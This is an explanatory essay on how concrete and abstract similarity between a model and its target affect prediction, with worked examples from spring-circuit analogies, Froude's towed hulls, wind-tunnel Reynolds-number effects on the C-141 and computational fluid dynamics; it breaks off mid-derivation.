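# Concrete and Abstract Similarity Between a Model and Its Target: Why Wind Tunnels and Computer Simulations Predict Differently

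## Two ways a model can resemble its target

Engineers and scientists often study one thing to learn about another. A shipbuilder tows a small hull through a tank of water before building the full-size ship, and a meteorologist runs a computer program to forecast the weather. Similarly, before a company releases an AI agent, a system that acts through tools or devices over several steps, its engineers may test the agent with invented users in mock surroundings. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to real users and surroundings.

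A model can resemble its target in two ways. In *concrete similarity*, the two are the same kind of thing, at the level of detail the question requires, and the same detailed processes produce their behaviour. The air in a wind tunnel resembles the air around an aircraft in this way. In *abstract similarity*, the model and target share a pattern of causal relations but not the processes that carry it out. A computer program that calculates an airflow resembles the airflow in this second way, since the program contains no moving air. Most of the literature calls the two kinds "material" and "formal". "Concrete" is less misleading than "material", which suggests "physical", because a physical model can also have only an abstract similarity to its target.

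### Object, target and validity

The *object* of a study is what the researcher handles and observes, and the *target* is what the researcher wants to know about. In *A tale of two methods*, the philosopher Winsberg (2009) illustrates the difference with two physicists who both study how a shock wave travels through a pair of fluids at supersonic speeds. One uses a tank of fluid and a mechanism for making shock waves, while the other uses a computer program based on the theory of fluid dynamics. Both physicists use an object to learn about a target, although it may seem that the one with the tank studies nature and the one with the computer studies only a model.

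But suppose both physicists want to learn about the jets of gas that form near black holes, which nobody has in a laboratory. The tank and the computer both differ enormously from a gas jet in scale and composition, so each physicist needs to show why results from the apparatus bear on the jets at all.

That argument concerns *external validity*, which is whether what the physicist found in the object also holds for the target. A result must first have *internal validity*, meaning that it is correct about the object itself and unaffected by outside interference. If the tank leaks, the physicist has not learned even how the tank behaves, and so has no result worth applying to the jets. If the tank is sound and the measurement flawless, the result can still be wrong about the jets.

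### A spring and a circuit

A much simpler pair of stand-ins makes it easier to see what each kind of similarity buys. Take a 1 kg mass that slides on a smooth track. A steel spring ties it to a wall and pulls back with 100 newtons for every metre of stretch. This is the target. If x is the distance of the mass from its resting point and x″ its acceleration, Newton's second law gives

m·x″ = −k·x

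with m = 1 kg and k = 100 N/m. Pull the mass aside, let go, and it swings at √(k/m) = √100 = 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 full swings every second.

Now take a loop of wire with a 1 henry inductor and a 0.01 farad capacitor in it. The inductor resists changes in the current, much as a mass resists changes in its velocity. The capacitor drives charge back the way it came, much as a stretched spring pulls back a mass. If q is the charge on the capacitor,

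L·q″ = −q/C

and the charge oscillates at 1/√(L·C) = 1/√0.01 = 10 radians per second. This is the equation of the spring with other letters in it, and the quantities pair off one by one.

| Spring and mass | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Displacement, in metres | Charge, in coulombs |
| Velocity | Current |
| Mass, 1 kg | Inductance, 1 H |
| Stiffness, 100 N/m | 1 divided by capacitance, 100 V per coulomb |
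| Applied force | Applied voltage |

One can find how fast the mass will swing by building the circuit and timing its oscillations. The circuit can also reproduce the effect of friction. If the track slows the mass with a force of 0.2 newtons for each metre per second of speed, a 0.2 ohm resistor has the same effect on the current, and the swings in both systems shrink to half their size in about seven seconds. But someone must first measure the friction and then add the resistor.

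We can also learn about the spring by testing a spare from the same box, made of the same steel and wire with the same number of turns. With a 1 kg mass on it, the spare also oscillates at 10 radians per second, so it has no advantage over the circuit so far.

Suppose somebody now pulls harder, with a force of 100 newtons. The equation predicts that the spring will stretch by one metre and return to its original length once the load is removed. But suppose the steel yields, leaving the real spring 20 centimetres longer than it was. The spare, under the same load, also stays 20 centimetres longer. In the circuit, the pull corresponds to 100 volts across the capacitor, which stores 1 coulomb. The charge returns to zero when the capacitor discharges, so the circuit doesn't reproduce the permanent stretch. A real capacitor also fails at a high enough voltage, but that voltage depends on its insulating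 layer and can't be used to predict when steel will yield.

An engineer could add components that leave some charge behind after an overload. To choose them, the engineer would need to know the load at which the steel yields and how much longer the spring stays afterward, or enough about how metals deform to work both out. The owner of the spare can pull it and measure what happens without knowing any of this.

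Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, uses the term *black-boxing* for getting an answer from a sample of the target's kind without knowing or modelling how the sample produces it. This is the main reason why the two kinds of model predict differently. A circuit or a program lacks any cause its builder left out, including those the builder didn't know about, while a sample contains its causes whether or not anyone has identified them. Whoever uses the sample needs good reason to think that it really is of the right kind, since a spare with a hidden crack in the wire would also give a clear but wrong answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, Roush rests the whole case for experiments on having such a reason.

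### Abstract similarity as a mapping

We can explain the resemblance between the spring and the circuit by saying that they obey the same equation, but many models and their targets aren't each described by a single equation. A more general account uses interventions, which are things somebody does to a system from outside.

Let s be a state of the circuit, that is, its charge and its current. Let T(s) be the translation of that state into a displacement and a velocity of the mass. Let A be something one can do to the circuit, including a wait of some fixed length afterwards, and let A* be the corresponding thing one can do to the spring and mass. The abstract similarity is exact when

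T(A(s)) = A*(T(s))

for every state s and every intervention A on an agreed list. Intervening on the circuit and then translating the outcome has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the spring.

Suppose the capacitor holds 0.05 coulombs and no current is flowing. We replace the 1 henry inductor with a 4 henry one, close the circuit and wait 0.314 seconds. The circuit oscillates at 1/√(4 × 0.01) = 5 radians per second, so it completes a quarter of a cycle. The charge reaches zero and the current reaches 0.25 amperes, which translates to the mass on the spring passing its resting point at 0.25 metres per second. We get the same result if we translate first. The starting state then becomes a mass held 5 centimetres from its resting point. We replace the 1 kg mass with a 4 kg one, let go and wait 0.314 seconds. The mass oscillates at √(100/4) = 5 radians per second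 and passes its resting point at 0.25 metres per second.

To share its target's causal pattern, a model must respond to interventions as the target does. A film of the mass swinging at 10 radians per second matches the undisturbed motion perfectly. But putting a heavier mass on the spring would change the real motion and not the film, so the film shares none of the causal pattern.

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, states a condition of this type in terms of causal models. A causal model consists of variables, equations for how each variable depends on the others, and a set of allowed interventions. One system is an abstraction of another when a diagram of the two models, with the maps between their states, *commutes*, meaning that both routes through it end in the same place. Simmons credits the idea to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and to Beckers and Halpern (2019), and adds an approximate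 version in which the two routes may end apart by less than a chosen tolerance. Simmons's worked example, a language model that imitates the toss of a fair coin, leaves out interventions for brevity, so it is a weaker test than the one the spring and the circuit have just passed.

If we overload the circuit with 100 volts, let the capacitor discharge, and then translate the result to the spring, we get a spring at its original length. But if we translate first, pull the spring with 100 newtons, and let go, it ends up 20 centimetres too long. The spring and circuit are therefore abstractly similar for gentle pulls and changes of mass, but not for overloads. A claim of abstract similarity is incomplete unless it lists the interventions it covers.

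The calculation compared two sets of equations, not an actual spring and capacitor. In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) draw a similar diagram with a physical system along the bottom and its abstract description along the top. One can let the system run and then describe where it ended up, or describe it first and calculate where it should end up. In practice the two results need only be "close enough", and how close depends on the job. More error is acceptable in a student's laboratory exercise than in the search for the Higgs boson. The description also depends on the theory used. For example, an electron is a wavefunction in quantum mechanics and a point mass in classical mechanics. An exact match between the two sets of equations is therefore useful only to the extent that each set fits its hardware, and the fit is poor for an overloaded spring.

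### From cats to economics

The distinction is older than computer simulation. In *The Role of Models in Science* (1945), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished formal and intellectual models from material ones. Today in Science History quotes them as saying that the best material model of a cat is another cat, "or preferably the same" one. The joke illustrates that as the resemblance becomes more concrete, the model ends up as the target itself. According to Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, mainstream philosophy of science took little notice of the paper.

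Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) set conditions for distinguishing material from formal analogy, which Nappo (2021) reconstructs in *Close encounters with scientific analogies of the third kind*. An argument from material analogy starts from likenesses that people can recognise before anyone makes the argument, and it requires a reasonable expectation that the same kind of causal relations connects the properties on both sides. Reasoning from a vaccine's effect in mice to its effect in humans relies on a material analogy, because the relevant parts of the two immune systems are alike. In a formal analogy, such as the one between the spring and the circuit, the only link is a one-to-one correspondence. Heat flow is nothing like an electric field, and temperature is nothing like voltage, but each plays the same part in its own theory as its counterpart.

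Nappo also corrects a common misreading of Hesse's term "material", which does not require the two things to share a physical property. Hesse counted light and sound as materially analogous. A bath of fluid that imitates a black hole is physical, but its similarity to the black hole is abstract. A software test environment that runs the same operating system, programs and file permissions as the deployed one is concretely similar to it, even though neither is a physical object.

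Herbert Simon applied the distinction to simulation in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), and Guala (2002) used it to define experiments and simulations. According to Winsberg, Guala counts a study as an experiment if its object has a "deep, material" similarity to the target and the same material causes operate in both. The study is a simulation if the similarity is only abstract and formal.

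Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that a laboratory experiment in economics supports stronger inferences about the world than a mathematical model does, because the experiment, like an economy, consists of people making decisions, whereas the model consists of mathematics. Morgan also argues that an experiment can *confound* economists by turning up behaviour that existing theory cannot explain, such as people who keep cooperating in games where each would do better by not cooperating. A model may surprise the economist who built it, but the economist can always trace the surprise back to the model's assumptions. Similarly, a spring that stays stretched would confound anyone who knew only the equation m·x″ = −k·x.

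Confounding is a real advantage of samples, but it does not justify the general ranking. Winsberg points out that a computer simulation of the planets based carefully on Newton's laws supports better predictions than almost any experiment, because the knowledge behind it is nearly unassailable. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, gives an opposing example. Nobody understands the human body well enough to predict from a program how a new combination of drugs will affect it, so mice are a better guide and human volunteers better still. Together, the examples suggest as a rule of thumb that samples are more useful the less we know about how the target works.

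### Winsberg's objections

Winsberg thinks that Guala's definition fails, and has two main objections.

The first problem is that any two things have some material in common. Engineers often try out designs for silicon devices by simulating them on a computer whose processor is also made of silicon, so some of the same material causes are at work in the processor and in the device. This seems to count as an experiment under the current definition, but surely it is a simulation, because the program would run just as well on a processor made of gallium arsenide. The definition needs to require *relevant* similarity, and Winsberg doubts that anyone can spell out what that is.

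The second objection is that the definition rules out failed experiments. If a study counts as an experiment only when the material similarity holds, then a study whose object turns out to be unlike its target was never an experiment. Winsberg's example is Galileo's argument about a weight dropped from the mast of a moving ship. The weight lands at the foot of the mast, and Galileo wanted to conclude that a weight dropped from a tower would land at the tower's foot even on a rotating Earth. A critic could doubt that the same causes act on a ship and on a planet. Under the definition, Galileo and the critic would then, oddly, be disagreeing about whether anyone had performed an experiment.

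This second objection is a good one against a definition of *experiment*, but it is much weaker against the two kinds of similarity if these are relations between an object and a target rather than types of study. Galileo relied on a concrete similarity between the ship and the Earth, the critic doubted it, and one of them was wrong about the world. A common way for a study to fail is to rely on a similarity that does not hold.

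The philosopher Wendy Parker proposed a different fix, in which experimenters *aim* for relevant material similarity and simulators aim for relevant formal similarity. Winsberg rejects this as well, because any two sufficiently complicated things are formally alike in some respect. He concludes that calling two objects "formally similar" can only mean that our best models of them are alike. He is right about this, which is why the mapping condition compares descriptions and needs its list of interventions. Without that list, someone could, with enough effort, match almost anything to a swinging mass after the fact.

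Winsberg himself locates the difference between experiment and simulation in what investigators must already know to justify inferring from object to target. Experimenters can often appeal to the belief that the two are the same kind of thing. People who run simulations have to trust their principles for building models of the target, which in the study of fluids come from established theory, physical intuition about the case, and computational tricks with a good record. They do not need to know the target's behaviour in advance, or there would be no reason to run the simulation. What investigators must know to justify the inference seems the right question to ask about any stand-in, whatever the study is called. The February 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes newer accounts that treat simulation as an instrument or a method of its own, rather than as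 modelling or experiment. Someone who adopts one of these accounts still has to show that a particular simulation resembles its target closely enough.

### Fine enough for the purpose

Parke has the better answer to the remaining case, the silicon chips. If "made of the same stuff" is read loosely enough, nearly every study in biology is a study of its own target, since living things all consist largely of the same few elements. Parke therefore requires the object and target to belong to the same relevant category at a level "sufficiently fine-grained" for the purpose of the study. A chemist who studies a sample of uranium to learn about uranium meets this standard as well as anyone could. Mice match humans less closely, and a plastic mouse matches a real mouse less closely still.

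The processor and the silicon device both belong to the kind "silicon", which is far too coarse for a question about how a particular device will perform. Winsberg's imaginary swap to gallium arsenide also provides a test, which is to change the object's material while keeping its abstract pattern and see whether the answer changes. The processor's answer does not change, so the silicon was contributing nothing to it.

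The same test shows that the spare steel spring serves as an abstract model when the question is how fast the mass oscillates. A brass spring wound from thicker wire can also have a stiffness of 100 N/m, and with a 1 kg mass it oscillates at the same 10 radians per second. The steel in the spare is as irrelevant to this prediction as the silicon in the processor. But brass and steel respond differently to an overload, so the material matters when the question is about that. Whether concrete similarity supports a prediction therefore depends on the question as well as on the model and its target.

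Material resemblance can be hard to assess. Parke gives the example of a colony of laboratory bacteria from which biologists drew conclusions about two different targets. One was bacteria in the wild, where it is easy to judge whether model and target are the same kind of thing. The other was any population of any species that had evolved under certain conditions and left traces in the fossil record. That description doesn't specify what the organisms are made of, so Parke concludes that it is unclear how one would assess their material resemblance to the colony.

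Degrees of concreteness also do not form a single scale. A steel spring could be modeled by a brass spring of the same shape or by a steel spring made from thinner wire. Which model is closer to the target depends on whether the question is about rust or stiffness.

A harder problem is that the right grain is often clear only afterwards. A tester who black-boxes a spring doesn't need to know how steel yields, but still needs to know which differences between two springs can matter. Someone who has never seen a spring fail has little basis for deciding that the alloy matters and the paint colour doesn't.

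## Ship and aircraft scale models

Engineers who test scale models of ships and aircraft have more basis for their predictions than someone who tests a spare spring, because a theory more than a century old specifies which changes in size, speed and fluid do not affect the result.

Without such a theory, even an excellent copy can mislead. In December 2003, exactly a hundred years after the Wright brothers' flight, a pilot tried to fly a full-size replica of their aircraft at the same site. The builders had used the original materials and some tools of the period, but the replica never left the ground. According to Sterrett's *Models of machines and models of phenomena*, the builders defended themselves by saying that they had almost perfectly reproduced a different event, the Wrights' failed attempt of May 1904, when there was too little wind. Take-off also depends on the air, which the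 builders could not copy.

Scale models rely on reasoning like that used to find a tree's height from its shadow. If a student 1.5 metres tall casts a 2-metre shadow and a nearby tree casts a 12-metre one, the tree is 9 metres tall, because the ratio of height to shadow is the same for both. In *Scale Modeling*, Sterrett describes the engineering method as a generalisation of this reasoning. Instead of ratios of lengths, engineers use *dimensionless numbers*, which combine speeds, lengths, densities and other quantities so that the units cancel. Two systems are physically similar with respect to a behaviour if they agree in every dimensionless number on which that behaviour depends. Engineers can then convert a measurement on one system into a prediction about the other. They call the similarity *dynamic* when the ratios between the forces agree.

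### Taking size out of the equation

Air and water both obey the Navier–Stokes equation, which is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. For a liquid, or for a gas moving much more slowly than sound, it reads

ρ·Dv/Dt = −∇p + μ∇²v + ρg

The left side is the density ρ times the parcel's acceleration. The right side is the sum of the forces on the parcel: the push from differences in the pressure p, the drag of the neighbouring fluid, which depends on the viscosity μ, and the parcel's weight.

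Now choose a length L that belongs to the craft, such as the length of its hull, and let V be its speed. Measure every distance in units of L, every velocity in units of V, every time in units of L/V and every pressure in units of ρV². Marking the new quantities with a dash, we have v = V·v′, p = ρV²·p′ and so on. When we substitute these, the acceleration and pressure terms each pick up a factor of ρV²/L, and the viscous term picks up μV/L². Dividing everything by ρV²/L leaves

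Dv′/Dt′ = −∇′p′ + (1/Re)·∇′²v′ + (1/Fr²)·d

where d is just an arrow of length one pointing down, and

Re = ρVL/μ  and  Fr = V/√(gL)

Re is the *Reynolds number*, the ratio of the fluid's inertia to its viscous forces. Fr is the *Froude number*, which compares inertia with gravity. Size, speed, density and viscosity now appear only in these two numbers. Two hulls of the same shape with the same Re and Fr therefore have the same equation, even if their lengths differ, and the water a third of the way along each hull moves at the same fraction of the hull's speed. In a turbulent flow, the eddies will match on average but not individually.

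Gravity matters to a ship because it pulls waves back down. Around an aircraft, with no water surface nearby, the weight of the air only adds a steady rise in pressure towards the ground, so the Froude number drops out. But a fast aircraft compresses the air. To show this effect, we can measure pressure in units of the surrounding air pressure p₀ instead, which makes the factor in front of the pressure term p₀/(ρV²). The speed of sound a satisfies a² = γp₀/ρ, where γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. The factor therefore equals 1/(γM²), where M = V/a is the *Mach number*, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound.

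An exercise in Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Dynamic Similarity* places two wing sections of the same shape at the same angle to the flow in two different gases.

| | Large section | Small section |
|---|---|---|
| Chord (front to back) | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Speed | 210 m/s | 140 m/s |
| Density of gas | 1.2 kg/m³ | 3.0 kg/m³ |
| Viscosity of gas | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ kg/(m·s) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ kg/(m·s) |
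| Speed of sound | 300 m/s | 200 m/s |
| Reynolds number | 14 million | 14 million |
| Mach number | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Every measured quantity differs, yet the two flows have the same pattern. The lift per metre of span is proportional to ρV² times the chord, and this product is 1.8 times as large for the large section. An engineer can therefore find the large section's lift per metre by measuring the small section's and multiplying by 1.8.

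### Froude's hulls and planks

A scale model of a ship, tested in water, cannot match both the ship's Froude number and its Reynolds number. A 1/25-scale model of a 150-metre ship is 6 metres long. If the ship travels at 10 metres per second, the model must travel at 10/√25 = 2 metres per second to keep the Froude number the same. Because the model is 25 times shorter and 5 times slower, its Reynolds number is 125 times smaller, about 12 million instead of 1.5 billion. Matching the Reynolds number instead would require towing the model at 250 metres per second. Both numbers would match in a liquid whose ratio of viscosity to density was 1/125 of water's, but even mercury's ratio is about one ninth of water's. Sterrett notes that such conflicts are normal. There are too few adjustable quantities to match all the numbers, so in general only a full-size model is exactly similar.

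Molland and Wilson's *The Development of Hydrodynamics* reports that shipbuilders in the early 1860s often installed the wrong engine power because nobody could predict a ship's resistance. The English engineer William Froude towed models of two hull shapes, Swan and Raven, behind a steam launch on the River Dart. He built them in lengths of 3, 6 and 12 feet to find out how the pull on the cable changed with size, according to the Science Museum Group's *One of four original Swan and Raven models*. Wind and waves on the river disturbed the results, and the Admiralty then paid £2,000 for a covered tank, according to RINA's *William Froude the father of hydrodynamics*.

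Froude saw that hulls of the same shape make similar waves when their speeds are proportional to the square roots of their lengths, which is the condition of equal Froude number. If inertia and gravity were the only forces at work, resistance would then scale as ρV²L², and the resistance of our ship would be 5² × 25² = 15,625 times that of its model, or 25 cubed. But Sterrett relates that Froude noticed small models behaved disproportionately and came to suspect that the water's viscosity was the cause.

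Froude divided a hull's resistance into friction and everything else, which is mainly the effort of making waves. He assumed that the friction equals that on a flat plank of the same length and area, and that the rest scales up by the cube rule. He measured the friction by drawing planks edgewise through water. *Report to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty on Experiments* gives results for planks up to 50 feet long, coated with varnish, paraffin wax, tinfoil, calico or sand. At 10 feet per second, the average friction on varnish was 0.41 pounds per square foot for a 2-foot plank and 0.25 pounds for a 50-foot one. The average is lower on a long plank because the front drags the water into motion, which reduces the friction on the rear. On the longest planks, calico nearly doubled the friction.

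Ships were much longer than 50 feet, and Froude admitted that the law behind the decline in friction per square foot "has yet to be discovered". He argued that he could estimate the friction on a 300-foot surface without it. By 50 feet the decline was so slow that the estimate would be nearly the same whether the decline continued at the same rate or stopped altogether, and the true value had to lie between those two estimates.

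Suppose our 6-metre model has 6.4 square metres of wetted hull and towing it at 2 metres per second takes 50 newtons. A friction formula that the International Towing Tank Conference adopted in 1957 gives 37 newtons of friction for the model. The other 13 newtons, multiplied by 15,625, become about 203,000 newtons on the ship. The same formula gives about 291,000 newtons of friction for the ship's 4,000 square metres of wetted hull, so the predicted total is 494,000 newtons. Without dividing the resistance this way, we would have multiplied all 50 newtons by 15,625, predicted 781,000 newtons, nearly 60 percent more, and ordered an engine that was far too large.

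Other naval architects were skeptical of Froude's proposal until he tested it at sea. A larger vessel towed HMS Greyhound, which let Froude measure her resistance directly, without the effects of a propeller. Molland and Wilson report substantial agreement with the prediction from the model, and the trial won the method acceptance. Few people have repeated the trial. In *Blind Resistance Prediction Using CFD*, Lopes, Eslamdoost and colleagues describe full-scale measurements as much scarcer than model ones, and cite the Greyhound and the Lucy Ashton, an old paddle steamer tested in the 1950s, as proof that such measurements are possible.

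The Greyhound trial was a good test of the predicted total resistance but a weak test of its division into friction and wave resistance, since an error in one could cancel an error in the other. The division is only approximate. *Scale effects and full-scale ship hydrodynamics* (Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik, 2022) explains that viscosity slows a layer of water along the hull. This layer alters the flow that makes the waves, and its thickness depends on the Reynolds number, so the waves also depend on the Reynolds number. A calculation for frictionless water gives a ship the same wave resistance forwards and backwards, but in real water the two differ. A 1971 analysis put the viscous contribution to wave resistance at up to 10 percent.

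The models also had a fault that Froude could not have recognised. In 1937 Lackenby replotted Froude's data against the Reynolds number and found that some of the flow had been smooth where the flow along a ship is turbulent. Since about the late 1940s testers have deliberately triggered turbulence on their model hulls. They also apply correction factors drawn from earlier comparisons of models and ships. The basic method is still used with these changes, and Terziev and colleagues conclude that full-scale computer simulation is not yet ready to replace it.

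### Pressurised and cold wind tunnels

Aircraft designers don't have to worry about the Froude number, but matching the Reynolds number is still difficult. Suppose a wing flies at 70 metres per second, about Mach 0.2. To reach the same Reynolds number in ordinary air, a one-tenth-scale model needs ten times the speed, 700 metres per second, which is about Mach 2. At that speed, strong shock waves would form around the model that don't occur around the real wing.

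Testing the model in water instead of air would reduce the required speed to 47 metres per second, because the ratio of viscosity to density is about 15 times lower in water. This works in principle for a slow aircraft, but not for a jet that cruises near the speed of sound. Sound travels about four times faster in water than in air, so the model's Mach number would be far too low.

A pressurised tunnel can match both the Reynolds number and the Mach number. At ten atmospheres air is ten times as dense, while its viscosity and speed of sound hardly change, so the one-tenth-scale model can run at the original 70 metres per second. But the air then pushes ten times as hard on every square centimetre of the model, which may bend in ways the real wing does not.

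Cold air avoids much of this. Cooling the air from 290 to 100 kelvin at constant pressure makes it 2.9 times as dense. It also reduces the speed of sound, and roughly the viscosity, by the square root of 2.9, or about 1.7. To keep the same Mach number, the operators slow the stream by 1.7, which cancels the gain from the lower viscosity, so the Reynolds number rises by 2.9. The force on the model depends on ρV², which stays the same because the slower stream offsets the greater density. Raising the pressure to about three and a half atmospheres then supplies the rest of the factor of ten. Large tunnels in the United States and Europe use both cold and pressure to come close to the Reynolds numbers of flight, but they are expensive and run far fewer tests than ordinary tunnels.

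A tunnel big enough for the real aircraft would remove the problem. According to Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, the largest tunnel, at NASA's Ames Research Center, has a test section 120 feet wide and 80 feet high and can hold an aircraft with its engines running. The tunnel's top speed is about 120 knots.

Most testers therefore settle for *partial similarity*, typically matching the Mach number and accepting a Reynolds number at least ten times too low. They often glue a strip of grit near the front of the model wing to make the *boundary layer*, the thin layer of slowed air next to the surface, turbulent at about the same place as in flight. They may also measure the forces at several Reynolds numbers and extend the trend. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University warns against assuming in advance that a number that might affect the result can be ignored.

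### The shock wave on the C-141

The Lockheed C-141, a military cargo jet of the 1960s, is the best-known case in which this practice failed. Loving's *Wind-Tunnel--Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow* found that wing pressures on a "cargo-transport airplane" differed between the tunnel and flight. It does not name the aircraft, but Cahill and Connor's *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation* (1979) reports the same discrepancy for the C-141.

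At Mach 0.75, the pressures from front to back of the wing followed the same curve in the tunnel as in flight, apart from a small shift in level. At Mach 0.85, the curves differed. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, and at this speed part of it moved faster than sound, at up to about Mach 1.3, before slowing abruptly through a shock wave. The shock was about 20 percent of the chord further back in flight than in the tunnel. The lift therefore acted further back too, and pushed the nose down harder than the designers had expected.

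Loving reports that tests with several amounts of twist in the wing ruled out flexibility as the main cause. The boundary layer was then suspected. A turbulent boundary layer is thicker relative to the wing at a low Reynolds number. Its relative thickness falls slowly as the Reynolds number rises, roughly in inverse proportion to the fifth root, but it falls by nearly half over the range of the C-141 data that Cahill and Connor collected, from a Reynolds number of 3 million to 75 million. In the tunnel, the thick layer broke away from the rear of the wing and pushed the shock forward. The grit strip worsened the problem by making the layer turbulent close to the front edge, so that it had almost the whole chord to thicken.

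The NASA researchers tested this explanation by moving the strip from 7.5 percent of the chord to 50 percent, and the shock moved back. When they removed the strip, the shock stood essentially where it had been in flight. They calculated that the boundary layer at the rear edge then had the same relative thickness as on the full-size aircraft. Loving called the conclusion tentative, but it is persuasive because removing the strip corrected the error, as it should have if the explanation was right.

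In 1975 Lockheed engineers tested half of a C-141 model at Reynolds numbers that filled the gap between the older tunnel tests and flight. From the results, Cahill and Connor attribute the discrepancy between tunnel and flight entirely to the Reynolds number, after allowing for the local angle of each part of the wing. But nobody could have predicted the flight result by extending the earlier curves, because their shape varied too much. The errors tend to be largest at high speed and high lift, the conditions that determine how strong the wing has to be.

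Cahill and Connor then looked for a better way to extrapolate, and by trial and error they found a combination of Mach numbers that put the measurements of separation, where the flow breaks away near the rear edge, onto a single curve. A higher Reynolds number moved the curve without changing its shape. This worked for the C-141 and the larger C-5, which have fairly similar wings, but failed on a third wing of a different design until they added the position of the shock to the formula. Their rule summarized the wings they had tried, so it had much less authority than a number derived from the equation of motion.

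### Real air in the wrong proportions

The wind tunnel tests that misplaced the C-141's shock used real air, which became turbulent, separated and formed a shock without anyone having to calculate how. This black-boxing is valuable because turbulence and separation are among the hardest things to compute. The prediction still failed because the causes, though all present, were in the wrong proportions. A scale model therefore needs both concrete similarity, which supplies the processes, and the right dimensionless numbers, which keep those processes in the same balance as in the target.

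The similarity is still concrete when water stands in for air, because both are viscous fluids. If we apply the test of changing the material, a wing at low speed gives the same result in either fluid, provided that the Reynolds number is the same. The relevant kind is therefore "viscous fluid", and "air" is more specific than necessary. A program that computes the flow can use the same equation and the same numbers, but the programmer usually has to supply an approximation for the turbulence.

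Engineers need to know which quantities matter, but they do not need the equation relating them. Suppose that the drag on a body depends only on the fluid's density ρ and viscosity μ and on the body's speed V and length L. Of these four quantities, only ρ and μ have mass in their units, so mass cancels only if we divide one by the other. The ratio ρ/μ has units of seconds per square metre. Multiplying by V leaves one over metres, and multiplying by L leaves a pure number, the Reynolds number. No other independent dimensionless combination of the four exists, so the drag divided by ρV²L² depends only on the Reynolds number for a given shape, and one measurement on a small body gives its value for every larger body of that shape at the same Reynolds number.

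But the units would still cancel if we left out gravity or the speed of sound when it belonged on the list, and the answer would be wrong for any ship that makes waves or any aircraft that makes shocks. Even with a complete list, we can't tell how much a mismatch will affect the result. The C-141's designers knew which numbers to match and that one of them was too low. This hardly mattered at Mach 0.75, but at Mach 0.85 it moved the shock by a fifth of the chord.

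Sterrett complains that philosophers of modelling have mostly ignored this theory. Many of them think of a model as an equation, and some believe that computers have made scale models obsolete. She replies that engineers still use scale models widely and that many of the computer programs depend on them for data. One of her examples is a model of the Mississippi basin that covered 40 acres and simulated a day of river flow in a few minutes. Its operators ran experiments on it before retiring it, to produce data for the programs that replaced it.

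She also objects that the philosopher Michael Weisberg's account, which treats similarity as a weighted matching of features, does not explain why a scale model works. Her objection seems justified. The two wing sections in the table differ in chord, speed, density, viscosity and speed of sound, yet their flows are the same. The Wright replica shared nearly every feature of the original but did not take off. Weisberg could answer that the dimensionless numbers are also features and deserve most of the weight, but he would then need the theory of dimensions to choose the weights.

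## Computed airflow and the Space Shuttle's first re-entry

A computer program that predicts airflow contains no air, so its programmers have to specify everything that the air in a wind tunnel does by itself. They start from the Navier–Stokes equation and add the rules that a flow conserves mass and energy. Engineers call this method *computational fluid dynamics*.

These equations describe each small parcel of air and don't directly give the lift of a wing. As Winsberg points out, unsolved equations do not yet describe what the fluid does. Nobody can solve them exactly for a shape as complicated as an aircraft, so programs solve them approximately.

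### Cells and time steps

The program divides the space around the aircraft into a grid of small cells and stores a density, a velocity and an energy for each. For each short time step, it calculates how much mass, momentum and energy crosses the walls between neighbouring cells, then updates the stored values.

Suppose air carries smoke at 10 metres per second along a pipe divided into cells 10 centimetres long. The first two cells are filled with smoke to a level of 100, the other cells are clear, and more smoke keeps entering from the left. In 0.005 seconds the air moves 5 centimetres, so half of each cell's contents pass into the next cell.

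| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Computed, after 0.005 s | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Computed, after 0.01 s | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Correct, after 0.01 s | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The total amount of smoke is right, but its edge is blurred, because the calculation treats the contents of each cell as evenly mixed. Momentum is blurred in the same way, which makes the computed air behave as if it were more viscous than real air. Smaller cells reduce the blur.

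The time step must also be short enough that the air crosses no more than one cell per step. In a step of 0.02 seconds the air would cross two cells, and the same rule would put twice the contents of cell 2 into cell 3. The smoke level there would be 200, higher than it was anywhere at the start. Smaller cells therefore need shorter steps. Halving the size of the cells in all three directions gives eight times as many cells and twice as many steps, or sixteen times the work.

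Programmers can check a grid by refining it and seeing whether the answer changes. This tests internal validity, or whether the program is solving its equations accurately. It can't show that the equations include everything that matters to the real aircraft.

### Eddies too small to compute

Most of the air next to an airliner's skin is turbulent, and its smallest eddies are around a tenth of a millimetre across. A program needs several cells to represent an eddy, so the cells might be 0.02 millimetres wide. If the airliner has 700 square metres of skin and the turbulent layer is 6 centimetres thick on average, the layer contains about 5 million billion cells. At 250 metres per second, air crosses one cell in 80 billionths of a second. If each time step moves the air by one cell, the program needs 2 million steps to move it the length of a 40-metre aircraft.

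At a thousand arithmetic operations per cell per step, this comes to about 10²⁵ operations. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion operations per second would need about four months to simulate the air passing the aircraft once. Storing the flow at one moment, with five numbers per cell, would take about 200 million gigabytes of memory. Designers need results for hundreds of combinations of speed, angle and flap setting.

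They therefore usually compute only the average flow. But the averaged equations still depend on the eddies. Suppose the speed at some point alternates between 8 and 12 metres per second. The average speed is 10, and its square is 100, but the average of the squares is (64 + 144)/2 = 104. The momentum a flow carries depends on the square of its speed, so a calculation that used only the average speed would miss the extra 4.

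Near a surface the most important missing term is the momentum that eddies carry towards the skin. Let Δu be the amount by which the speed along the surface differs from its average at some moment, and let Δw be the same for the speed away from the surface. Air moving towards the skin (negative Δw) usually comes from a faster layer (positive Δu), so the product Δu·Δw is negative on average. The resulting drag of each layer on the next is

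τ = −ρ⟨Δu·Δw⟩

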